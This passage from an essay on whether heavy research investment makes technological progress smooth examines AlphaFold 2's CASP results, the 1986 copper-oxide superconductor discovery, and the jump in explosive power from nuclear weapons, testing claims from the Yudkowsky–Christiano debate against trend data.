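Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. A score around 20 is largely random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the overall fold right. One that scores above 90 is about as good as an experimental result, because experiments have errors too.

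### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

The figures below for all targets are median scores from Guinness World Records. The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable resemblance to any protein of known shape. For these, the 2016 and 2018 figures are CASP's averages for the best models submitted by any group, while the 2020 figure is for AlphaFold 2 alone.

| Round | All targets | Hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
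| 1994 | 47 | – |
| 2002 | about 60 | – |
| 2016 | about 60 | 52.9 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | about 66 | 65.7 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | 87.0 |

CASP found that accuracy on proteins resembling known ones improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years. The organisers use different proteins in each round, so scores can stay flat while methods improve if the proteins get harder. Guinness World Records therefore oversimplifies when it describes the scores as stagnating after 2002.

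DeepMind started work on AlphaFold in 2016 and won the 2018 round. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who attended, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the 2018 result was within the usual bounds of academic progress, though faster. He thought the 2020 result was very different.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted about two-thirds of the targets roughly as accurately as an experiment. Other groups did better on only four of the 96 targets. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that the best of the other teams typically scored 75 on moderately difficult targets, and AlphaFold 2 about 90. CASP also ranks groups by adding up, over all targets, how many standard deviations they score above the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2's total was 244 and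 its closest competitor's was 92.

### Fifty years ahead, or one

The size of the jump depends almost entirely on which earlier years set the trend:

| Trend | Points gained per year | Prediction for 2020 | Actual score | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets, 1994–2016 | 0.59 | 62.4 | 92.4 | 51 |
| All targets, 1994–2018 | 0.79 | 67.6 | 92.4 | 31 |
| All targets, 2002–2016 | 0 | 60 | 92.4 | No finite answer |
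| Hardest targets, 2016–2018 | 6.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 1.3 |

The last row compares slightly different statistics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues' trend line for the most difficult targets ends at roughly 85, but using that value only lowers the answer to one year.

The size of the 2018 advance depends just as much on which earlier trend it is compared with. CASP reports that, for proteins that resemble known ones, accuracy improved twice as much between 2014 and 2018 as between 2004 and 2014. More than half of the 2014–2018 gain came by 2016, so the 2018 round added at most about as much as the decade to 2014. That would put it up to eight years ahead of the 2004–2014 trend, but not ahead of the 2014–2016 trend.

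A forecaster in 2018 would have had good reason to use the faster recent trend. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed that year's hardest targets, wrote in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that the field had gone through two huge transformations in a row. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that the problem wasn't solved but might be within two more rounds, or four years, if the new trend continued, and it ended up taking two years.

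However, DeepMind produced part of that recent trend itself, so AlphaFold 2's fit with the trend tells us little about whether a crowded field moves smoothly on its own. Compared with the longer record, which is mostly other people's work, AlphaFold 2 is a large jump. A forecaster who had kept up with the field should have been only mildly surprised in 2020, but one who had extrapolated from the contest's first two decades should have been very surprised.

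### A hundred small groups

Protein structure prediction was not neglected by headcount. Abriata and Dal Peraro count 107 groups in their part of the 2018 contest, and 97 groups from 19 countries took part in 2020. AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the field had dozens of academic groups and probably low hundreds of researchers.

There seems to be no published total for public spending on the problem. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences pays for the centre that runs CASP, but in 2025 Moult told STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about a year. Drug companies had the most obvious commercial interest in the problem. In his essay, AlQuraishi was scathing about how little they had achieved, which he blamed on their focus on particular drug targets instead of basic research.

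A surge in the total amount of work doesn't explain DeepMind's lead. Suppose DeepMind had 30 people on the project for four years, or 120 person-years. If 200 researchers elsewhere had worked on the problem for just the ten years before DeepMind started, they had already put in 2,000 person-years. DeepMind would have added 6 percent, far short of the near-tripling needed for a ten-year jump in the earlier surge example. The 30 and the 200 are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

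Computing power probably doesn't explain it either. Guinness World Records says AlphaFold 2 takes a few weeks to reach an answer on 16 TPUs, equivalent to 100–200 GPUs. That must be the training time, since AlphaFold 2 had to return dozens of predictions within weeks, like every other entrant. This is a lot of computing for one university group, and it doesn't include failed experiments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other participants together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but that their effort was "fragmented over multiple competitive groups". They add that the American funding system encourages small projects.

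Fragmentation matters so much because the record at CASP is the best single entry, while the averaging argument for smooth progress treats a field's progress as the sum of many contributions. If the scores of 100 groups follow a bell curve, the best will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With 200 groups, it will be about 2.75. Doubling the field's effort by adding groups therefore raises the record by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a newcomer with a better way of working can still beat them all.

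Groups learn from each other, since CASP publishes the predictions and holds a conference after each round. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say DeepMind's 2018 methods built directly on ideas from this community. So the small groups' work accumulated, but it took a larger team to combine much of it.

The groups were also less independent than one would expect from their number. Adding more groups does little to correct a wrong assumption that the whole field shares. In 2008 CASP added a category for refining rough predictions, on the assumption that only physical simulation of the atoms could make them really accurate. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy without a separate physical simulation.

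### More data or better networks?

The field's data had been growing for years. One of the main methods compares the sequences of related proteins. Two amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution, so researchers can use these paired changes to guess which parts of the chain are in contact.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the accuracy of these guesses stayed at around 20 percent from 2000 to 2014 despite huge amounts of new sequence data, so more data alone was not enough. According to CASP, the best method was 27 percent accurate in 2014, 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018. Better statistics brought the gain between 2014 and 2016, and deep learning brought the gain between 2016 and 2018.

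The 2016 gain counts against the smoothing claim because it came before DeepMind entered. A crowded field made almost no progress for fourteen years and then nearly doubled its accuracy in one round. In that round, 26 methods beat the best method of 2014, so the gain was not one group's lucky result. The groups seem to have stalled and then improved together, as you would expect if they were relying on similar methods.

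Data still mattered, because AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. Even at $100,000 each, determining these by experiment would have cost $17 billion. Little of that money was aimed at prediction, but it produced a large body of data for a good enough network to learn from once someone built one. As with Go, how much the advance cost depends on whose earlier spending you count.

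DeepMind's rivals could use the same public protein structures, so its lead more likely came from the design of its network. The 2018 version of AlphaFold estimated the distances between pairs of amino acids and needed another step to turn them into a shape. AlphaFold 2 produced the three-dimensional coordinates directly. It replaced convolutions, which look for patterns among neighbouring points in a grid, with attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input matter most to each other. DeepMind also built some facts about chemical bonds into the network and trained it to estimate its own errors.

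About half the teams in 2020 mentioned deep learning in their summaries, so it wasn't a neglected approach within a crowded field. The other teams did lack this particular combination, but that is weak evidence of neglect, because you can describe almost any winning method narrowly enough that nobody else was using it.

### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind's first lead lasted no more than two years. By 2020, other groups had clearly overtaken the 2018 version of AlphaFold, and automatic servers roughly matched it, even though DeepMind hadn't released its code.

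The second lead was larger but may have ended even sooner. Less than a year after the 2020 results, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported similar accuracy with its own network, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind had outlined its main changes at the CASP conference, so Baker's group might not have got there as quickly alone. But the short gap does suggest that a result 51 years ahead of the trend can be much less than 51 years ahead of competitors.

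Other groups also built on DeepMind's work. In 2022 the success rate for predicting complexes of several proteins rose from 31 to 90 percent. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* attributes this largely to groups adding DeepMind's AF2-Multimer to their own systems. DeepMind later extended its method in AlphaFold 3, which other teams reproduced as Boltz-2 and Chai-1, according to Tamarind Bio's *Structure Prediction*.

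Progress on single proteins has since slowed, partly because little is left to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that in 2024 the competitors got the fold of every target right. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.8 for AlphaFold 3 on 12 single-chain proteins from that round.

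CASP reports a plateau in some areas and now concentrates on problems that remain difficult for AlphaFold 3, such as predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, modelling for the 2026 round was due to end on 31 August, with a conference in December.

### Does a crowded field count as heavy effort?

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky lists AlphaFold 2 among his examples of sudden progress. He says it shocked the field, even after the first AlphaFold, by combining ideas that already existed separately. In his view, only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated, and AlphaFold 2 refutes the expectation that someone else would first have a version 90 percent as good.

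He is right about the gap in 2020. On moderately difficult targets, the other teams' score of 75 was about 83 percent of AlphaFold 2's, but the difference in usefulness was probably larger, because AlphaFold 2 was often accurate enough to replace an experiment. His claim that only DeepMind could do it is less convincing, because Baker's group followed so soon.

Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how large the community working on it was, and guessed that its value was fairly small. At this point he proposed his test of comparing an advance's value with the money invested in it.

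In a rough version of that test, 120 person-years at $500,000 each would have cost DeepMind $60 million. If an experiment costs $100,000, AlphaFold 2 would have to replace 600 experiments to repay that, and 6,000 to reach the tenfold return that Christiano wouldn't find surprising. It could plausibly have replaced more than 6,000, but many of its predictions are for proteins that nobody would have paid to study, and researchers still check important predictions by experiment.

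Christiano also said that a new competitor can win by a wide margin if it is improving faster than everyone else. He expected such a competitor to enter when it was slightly behind the leaders, not when it was ready to leap past them. DeepMind entered at a point between these two. Its 2018 entry won clearly, but by much less than its successor did, so rivals had two years' warning.

This case counts against the smoothing claim if heavy effort means many capable people competing on a clear target, because the field had plenty of that. Christiano's supporters could reply that effort was light, because no group before DeepMind had a large team of engineers building one system. The distinction is reasonable, since ten groups of three people can try more ideas than one group of thirty but may be unable to build something that needs all thirty.

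But it narrows the claim. Smooth progress would require both a large number of researchers and several rivals able to fund a project as big as the leader's. Even that might not have been enough in 2020, when Microsoft and Tencent also entered the contest. Neither came close to AlphaFold 2, though it isn't clear how hard they tried.

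## High-temperature superconductors

The researchers who made the 1986 breakthrough in superconductivity used a kind of material that most of the field had dismissed, whereas AlphaFold 2 won with deep learning, which about half of its rivals were also using.

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, so a current in a closed loop can keep flowing without a power supply. This happens only below the material's critical temperature, which is measured in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). A superconductor also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior, which physicists usually treat as proof that a material is superconducting. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury, which has a critical temperature of 4.2 K. The metric here is the highest critical temperature of any known material.

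### Stuck at 23 kelvin

The highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly for most of the twentieth century. Niobium nitride reached 16 K in 1941, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts as a jump of 14 years' progress at the previous rate. A compound of niobium and germanium reached 23.3 K in 1973, bringing the average rise since 1911 to about 0.31 K a year. That record stood for 13 years.

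There seems to be no published count of the laboratories trying to raise the record critical temperature before 1986, but their methods are clearer. Europhysics News' *The Prizes of High T* (1988) describes successive generations of metallic materials. The first were niobium-titanium alloys, with critical temperatures of about 11 K, and the second were compounds of niobium with aluminium, gallium, tin or germanium, at over 20 K. A third generation had a lower critical temperature, nearer 15 K, but could withstand much stronger magnetic fields. Magnet builders care about fields and currents as well as temperature, so some of this effort was not aimed at the record.

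Theory also discouraged people from looking for much higher temperatures. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity in metals in 1957 with what physicists call BCS theory. Vibrations of the atoms draw electrons into pairs, and the pairs move through the material without resistance. In its simplest form the theory gives

critical temperature = 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

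where θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, and λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations. If θ is 300 K, a coupling of 0.3 gives 12 K and a coupling of 0.4 gives 28 K.

Physicists widely took the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. The formula has no such ceiling, so the limit depended on how strong the coupling could get before the material changed into something else. It was reasonable to worry about such a change, because when researchers in the 1970s tried to improve an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth that superconducted at 13 K, it changed structure and became an insulator.

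Oxides also seemed unpromising simply because most of them are ceramics that conduct electricity badly. Still, the barium-lead-bismuth oxide was easy to make, and its discovery in 1975 led to more work in the United States and Japan. Its critical temperature, however, was 10 K below the record.

### The Zurich project

Alex Müller, a physicist at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, had spent years studying oxides. In 1983 he asked a younger colleague, Georg Bednorz, to help him look for superconductivity in them. According to the University of Zurich, they kept the work confidential, as a "submarine project". In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), Bednorz and Müller recall that they had to share another group's equipment until 1985, and that Bednorz made his measurements late in the evening.

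Bednorz and Müller looked for superconductivity in oxides in which they expected electrons and vibrations to interact unusually strongly. They worked on nickel oxides for two years without finding a superconductor. Then, in late 1985, Bednorz read an article by French chemists who were studying an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a possible catalyst. He prepared samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurements until January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had samples whose resistance began to drop at 35 K.

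They were also lucky that their process failed to reproduce the French compound, which doesn't superconduct, and instead produced a mixture containing one that does. The two had worked for two and a half years, which amounts to at most five person-years.

Others could have made the discovery much earlier. Bednorz and Müller note that chemists had been studying layered copper oxides as catalysts since 1973. In *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, Barth and Marx count only 25 articles before 1985 on the family of copper oxides that includes the Zurich material. Few people made these compounds, and those who did had no reason to cool them to 35 K.

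Magnesium diboride is an even better example of a missed opportunity. Chemists had known this simple compound for about half a century before someone found in 2001, largely by chance, that it superconducts at almost 40 K. It seems to be a fairly conventional superconductor. If a laboratory had tested it in 1973, the record would have been about 50 years ahead of trend. This counts against the argument that researchers soon use up easy gains, because they only had to cool a known compound and test it.

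### The rush

Many earlier claims of high critical temperatures had not held up, and Bednorz and Müller cautiously titled their first paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity". Their audiences were still sceptical in autumn 1986, although the pair had by then shown that the material expelled magnetic fields. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, recalls that the turning point for many people in the field came in early December, when a group from Tokyo announced at a meeting in Boston that it had confirmed the result.

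Progress was then fast. Replacing barium with strontium raised the critical temperature to nearly 40 K. Paul Chu's group in Houston put the original material under pressure and reached almost 50 K. Using a smaller atom can have a similar effect, because it pulls its neighbours closer together. In late January 1987, Maw-Kuen Wu and two students in Alabama, James Ashburn and Chuan-Jue Torng, replaced lanthanum with the smaller element yttrium and found a compound with a critical temperature of about 93 K.

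The American Physical Society's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls Chu's collaboration a long shot in a race dominated by IBM, Bell Labs, Argonne National Laboratory and groups in Russia, China and Japan. It quotes Chu as saying that laboratories seldom calibrated their low-temperature thermometers above 25 K. To check the result quickly, the group replaced its liquid helium with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, and the material still superconducted.

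Hundreds of laboratories soon joined in, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*. Gwynne's *Superconductivity Surge Mobilizes Lab Chiefs* reported at the time that research managers were struggling over how to divide scarce people, money and equipment. By January 1988, Europhysics News counted more than a thousand publications on the new materials. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put federal spending on high-temperature superconductors at about $95 million for 1988. The record temperature for superconductivity reached 105 K in 1987 and about 125 K in 1988.

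The largest jump, to the 93 K compound, therefore came after researchers had begun putting heavy effort into copper oxides. But it came only about eight weeks after the announcement in Boston, so most of the money and papers came later. Competition sped up the discovery of the compound but did not make progress towards it gradual.

One reason is that nobody needed to build the slightly worse versions that Christiano expects to come first. Such versions of the yttrium compound exist, because its critical temperature depends on its oxygen content. A version with less oxygen becomes superconducting at about 55 K, and careless heat treatment can produce one that doesn't superconduct at all. But researchers make all of them by baking much the same powder, and the best version costs no more than the others.

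### How far ahead of trend?

AI Impacts puts the first copper oxide 26 years ahead of trend and the yttrium compound 140 years ahead. It treats only the second as a large, robust jump. That estimate leaves out the results from the weeks in between. The table applies AI Impacts' method to different versions of the record:

| Earlier trend | Gain per year (K) | Prediction for 1987 (K) | Years ahead at 93 K |
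|---|---|---|---|
| All materials, ending at 35 K | 0.41 | 35.4 | 140 |
| All materials, ending at 40 K (with strontium) | 0.48 | 40.5 | 110 |
| All materials, ending at 50 K (under pressure) | 0.61 | 50.6 | 69 |
| Oxides only, from 0.3 K in 1964 to 35 K in 1986 | 1.58 | 36.6 | 36 |

The third row is debatable because a material under high pressure is arguably different from one at ordinary pressure. But AI Impacts's later data include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure. The yttrium compound is well past the ten-year threshold in every version.

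The oxide trend would also have given some warning of the 1986 result. The highest transition temperature among oxides rose from 0.3 K in 1964 to 13 K in 1973, more than four times as fast as the overall record had been rising. Someone who extended both lines in 1973 would have expected oxides to overtake other materials around 1982 and to reach 31 K by 1986, close to what happened. But the oxide line rests on very few points, and the oxide record then didn't rise for over a decade, so most forecasters would have abandoned the trend by 1985.

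A surge in effort explains at most part of the jump. The rise from 25 articles to a thousand is fortyfold, and in the earlier example of a surge, a fortyfold rise in cumulative effort produces about 39 years of progress at once. But papers are a crude measure of effort, and most of the thousand came after the 93 K result. The better explanation is that someone found an unusually good material while spending very little money.

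Later progress fits the argument about easy gains much better. Barth and Marx count around 65,000 articles and patents on the main family of copper oxides by 2006, with output peaking around 1989. Over that period the record at ordinary pressure rose only from 125 K to 133 K, which a mercury compound reached in 1993. Viktor Holm writes in an online article that Chu and a colleague reported 151 K in March 2026, which would break that record.

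### Which field was crowded?

The search for higher critical temperatures was probably a busy field in 1986, but the search among copper oxides consisted of two researchers with borrowed equipment. Supporters of the claim that heavy investment makes progress smooth can defend it whatever the outcome if they choose which search counts as the field after seeing who made the discovery.

Commenters on the 2021 exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano raised this problem. One pointed out that small startups often succeed where large companies have failed. A defender of smooth progress can say that the startup was alone in working on its problem, but must then justify drawing the boundary there instead of around the whole software industry. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general was busier if it includes balloons and airships. If a small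 group one day builds transformative AI with an unexpected technique, people could say afterwards that the technique had been uncrowded.

Another reader replied that the average has to include failed startups. If startups earn 10 percent on average while the rest of the economy earns 5, the successes look like ordinary rewards for risk. An average return of 100 percent would be a problem for Christiano's view. The first reader answered that this only shows that expected progress is smooth, and actual progress can still be abrupt. That seems right, since an investor with shares in every superconductivity project might have earned a normal return even though the record jumped in 1987.

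A third reader suggested that the boundary problem is less serious than it looks. Progress should be jumpy in narrow fields and smoother in broad ones, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. This helps for a metric such as total economic output, but not much for a record like the one at CASP, which depends on the single best result.

The reader who had raised the boundary problem also doubted that effort makes progress smooth. Many people will work in a field that offers many small, worthwhile improvements, but few can contribute to one that offers a few large ones. The number of people in a field would then be evidence of the kind of progress available today, but little evidence of whether a different kind will appear later. Superconductivity supports this view, because people rushed into copper oxides after a sudden advance made easy gains available.

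### Horses and cars

One reader observed that breeders had made racehorses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century, but that anyone who had planned the future of transport around better horses would not have foreseen cars and aeroplanes.

Christiano agreed that new methods often overtake old ones. He thinks they usually start out worse, improve faster and pass the old method at a point people can see coming. For example, he believes bad cars existed long before good ones. In an important field, he expects spending on the new method to reach a significant fraction of spending on the leading one before it catches up. He would be surprised if a technology few people were working on suddenly overtook the best one at a task people care about a lot. He accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress.

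Another reader reversed his point, arguing that few people invest in a method while it is worse than its rival, so there is more room for rapid improvement once they switch to it. This is probably the strongest objection to the smoothing claim, and superconductivity fits it closely. Oxides were worse than metals for decades and got little attention. Within two years of an oxide first taking the record, researchers had found several that were far better.

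Christiano's expectation about spending also fails here, because nobody was investing heavily in copper oxides before they overtook metals. He made an exception for private projects that aren't made public for a while, and Müller's "submarine project" was one, although Christiano probably had much larger projects in mind.

His best defence is that superconductivity was not important enough. Even at the height of the excitement, OTA's figure of $95 million was well under 1 percent of the $60 billion that the US government spent on research and development that year. The new materials also carried too little current to be very useful right away. If "a task people care about a lot" means one with a large market, a record temperature in a laboratory doesn't qualify. But that defence works only if its supporters say beforehand how large the market has to be.

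### A version that could fail

Christiano gave one figure that helps to make the claim testable. He said it didn't seem at all plausible that more than 30 percent of progress comes from unexpected methods that leap over the competition. A version of the claim that could turn out to be wrong might go like this:

- Someone with no stake in the debate lists the metrics and ranks them by total spending on improving each one, by any method, over the previous ten years.
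- A method counts as neglected if it received less than 5 percent of that spending three years before its advance.
- Over the next twenty years, jumps of ten years or more by neglected methods supply less than 30 percent of progress in the top quarter of the list, and a smaller share than in the bottom quarter.

The figures of 5 percent, three years and twenty years are arbitrary, but anyone can choose others before the results are known. The field always means everyone working on the metric, so nobody can narrow it afterwards to fit the winner.

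Under these rules, both copper-oxide jumps came from a neglected method, because hardly anyone was looking for superconductivity in copper oxides three years before each one. The two jumps, from 23.3 K to 35 K and from 35 K to 93 K, together make up 54 percent of the rise from 4.2 K in 1911 to 133 K in 1993. One metric can't refute a claim about the average of many. Without spending figures from before 1986, nobody can say whether superconductivity belongs in the top quarter of the list.

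## Nuclear weapons

The first atomic bombs took nearly $2 billion and about half a million workers, whereas Bednorz and Müller found a new class of superconductors with borrowed equipment. The bomb is the standard example of a sudden advance made with massive effort, so it poses a problem for the view that heavy investment makes progress smooth.

Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the number of tons of TNT that do the same work as one ton of the explosive. Gunpowder has a factor of about 0.5. A thousand years after its invention, chemists had only reached a factor of about 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, weighed about 4.7 tons and exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT, which gives it a factor of about 4,500.

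AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts Fat Man about 7,000 years ahead of trend. A rough calculation gives about 5,500 years. The factor had risen from 0.5 to 2 in about a thousand years, doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11 doublings. A linear trend makes the jump far bigger, because at 1.5 per thousand years the factor would take about three million years to reach 4,500. No plausible curve removes this jump, although a different choice of curve did remove the jumps in the Royal Navy's ships.

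Conventional explosives weren't a neglected field, since armies had strong reasons to want more powerful shells. Yet the energy in a kilogram of explosive rose by only 20 percent in the century before 1945, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022).

### From $6,000 to $2 billion

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. This process, called fission, releases energy, and by 1939 many physicists thought it might make a bomb possible. The US government's first grant for uranium research, in 1940, was $6,000, and budgets stayed small through 1941. President Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy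 Technology R&D Programs*, the original cost estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

The Manhattan Project ended up costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945 in the dollars of the time:

| | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plants, Oak Ridge | 1,005 | 53% |
| Plutonium production, Hanford | 390 | 21% |
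| Other facilities at Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Raw materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
| Bomb design laboratory, Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and overheads | 107 | 6% |

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that the Manhattan Project was more about industrial production than scientific research. About 80 percent of the money went to plants for making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*).

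The project cost nearly two-thirds as much as all the other bombs, mines and grenades that the US Army bought during the war, and about a third as much as its tanks. But it cost less than 2 percent of the value of all American munitions produced between 1940 and 1944, which was $106 billion according to figures in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988).

No other country spent anything like this before 1945. Germany's programme cost roughly $2 million and never reached industrial production, which Wellerstein considers a more important reason for its failure than any gaps in German physics. Japan's army and navy each had a small project, and neither came close to separating enough uranium for a bomb. The Soviet project started small in 1943 and became a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

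### What made the jump so large?

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) considers several possible causes of the jump. A useful test of each is whether the jump would still have happened without it.

The most basic factor is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium stores about 80 million, some 17 million times as much. Very little lies between chemical and nuclear sources. Compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel on Grace's list, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the weakest nuclear source, decaying tritium, stores more than 580,000.

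Without this gap between the energy in uranium and in TNT, there would have been no jump, however much the United States spent. The gap is so wide that even a very inefficient bomb could be far more powerful than the same weight of TNT. Fat Man released only about one four-thousandth of the energy available from uranium weighing as much as the whole bomb.

But early versions of a new technology can get so little of its potential benefit that they barely beat the old one. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which could ultimately go much faster than cars with piston engines. The first ones to break the speed record did so by only a small margin.

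She thinks critical mass ruled out such a gentle start for nuclear weapons. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and the reaction grows. If it doubles at every step, splitting all the atoms in a kilogram takes about 80 steps and less than a millionth of a second. Half a critical mass, however, produces no nuclear explosion.

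A commenter on Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. If the chain reaction starts too early, as it tends to with plutonium from ordinary power reactors, the bomb blows apart and releases less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT. The United States later deliberately built a low-yield nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons.

The objection is correct, but such bombs would still have been a huge jump on this metric. If Fat Man had failed and released only 500 tons, its factor would have been about 106, nearly 3,000 years ahead of the rough trend above. It would have been less than a century ahead only if it had released under 11 tons. The Davy Crockett's projectile weighed about 35 kg, so its factor was nearly 300.

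AI Impacts concludes that the jump in explosive power came from the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions rather than from the chain reaction. The energy gap probably does explain the size of the jump, but critical mass better explains why nobody first made a weak nuclear explosive in a laboratory.

Grace also suggests that physicists understood nuclear weapons late, when it was already worth building them on a huge scale. Earlier understanding would have changed when the jump happened, but probably would not have prevented it. She argues that if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and spent a tiny amount on weapons each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones. But late understanding helps explain why spending rose so abruptly.

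### Would slower spending have made a weaker bomb?

A surge in spending on chemical explosives couldn't have produced a similar advance. Suppose cumulative effort had grown by just 1 percent a year during the century when these explosives improved by 20 percent. If the relationship between effort and improvement had stayed the same, armies would have had to multiply cumulative effort by about two billion billion to get a 2,250-fold improvement.

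Slower spending on nuclear weapons would have delayed the bomb without much reducing its lead over conventional explosives. If the United States had spread the $1.89 billion over 20 years from 1942, the last of the money would have arrived around 1962 instead of 1945. At their earlier rate, conventional explosives would have improved by about 3 percent in those 17 years, and the bomb's lead was equal to several thousand years of progress at that rate.

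Later programmes support this. Grace notes that other countries spent much less than the United States, yet their first tests were about as powerful as Fat Man or more so. The Soviet Union's first test released the equivalent of about 22,000 tons of TNT in 1949, Britain's 25,000 in 1952, France's 70,000 in 1960 and China's 22,000 in 1964. These countries already knew that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union copied Fat Man from stolen plans, so their tests aren't fully independent evidence. North Korea's first test, in 2006, probably released the equivalent of less than 1,000 tons, but even that bomb may have released much more energy than the same weight of TNT.

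The United States spent much of the money to get a bomb sooner. The enrichment plants used three different methods because nobody knew which would work best. After the first test, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, suggested using the uranium from Little Boy, the bomb later dropped on Hiroshima, to make several more efficient bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because it would take too long.

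Grace suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money, rather than the money causing the jump. She compares this to toothpaste sold only in large buckets, which you might buy if you couldn't get a small tube. Governments couldn't buy a slightly better explosive for a moderate sum, so they had to spend a great deal or do without. Heavy spending and a large jump can then occur together because the technology requires both. Grace calls her explanations speculative, but this one shows why a correlation between surges in spending and jumps wouldn't prove that the surges cause the jumps.

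### Physics or production?

Korzekwa's essay for AI Impacts describes four patterns in major inventions. First versions are almost always terrible, later versions improve quickly, lesser-known advances tend to come shortly before the famous one, and experts disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. As an example of a poor first version, the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa hasn't tested the patterns rigorously, and he sees a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

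The atomic bomb fits several common patterns in technological progress. Manhattan Project scientists disagreed widely about how powerful it would be, and some expected it to fail completely. By 1960, some nuclear weapons released about 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the first. But Korzekwa considers the bomb the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are terrible. He attributes this to the need to build a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials. Without those constraints, he thinks it would probably have been easier to start with a test device that was useless in war.

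In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader strongly disagreed, arguing that a weaker test device would have saved little because the hardest part was making enough fissile material, and physics determines how much a bomb needs. The reader added that later designers had to work hard to make nuclear weapons weak enough to compare with conventional ones.

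Korzekwa replied that the easier device would have been larger and heavier, not necessarily weaker. The simplest design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, would have been too long to fit in an aircraft if it used plutonium. He also thought physics alone did not explain the sudden arrival of usable weapons, because learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was part of the technological progress.

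The reader answered that Little Boy was the kind of crude, heavy prototype Korzekwa had in mind, yet it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa conceded that this was a fair point, but said Little Boy contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which discouraged experiments. Lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources, but they were cheap to experiment with, so nobody needed the first one to be useful. Light intensity then doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. At that pace, a 2,250-fold improvement takes five and a half years.

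Production costs are a good explanation for why a usable weapon followed the first test within three weeks. But they don't explain the jump in power per unit of weight. A bomb as powerful as Fat Man would have had to weigh about 9,000 tons, as much as a cruiser, to be less than a century ahead of trend.

The reader added that the masses of atoms would have been a better guide to the bomb than the history of explosives. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus weigh about 0.1 percent less than the original, and by Einstein's equation

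energy = mass × (speed of light)²

each missing gram becomes as much energy as about 21,000 tons of TNT. A physicist could have estimated the size of the jump this way before anyone knew how to build a bomb.

### No clear jump in cost

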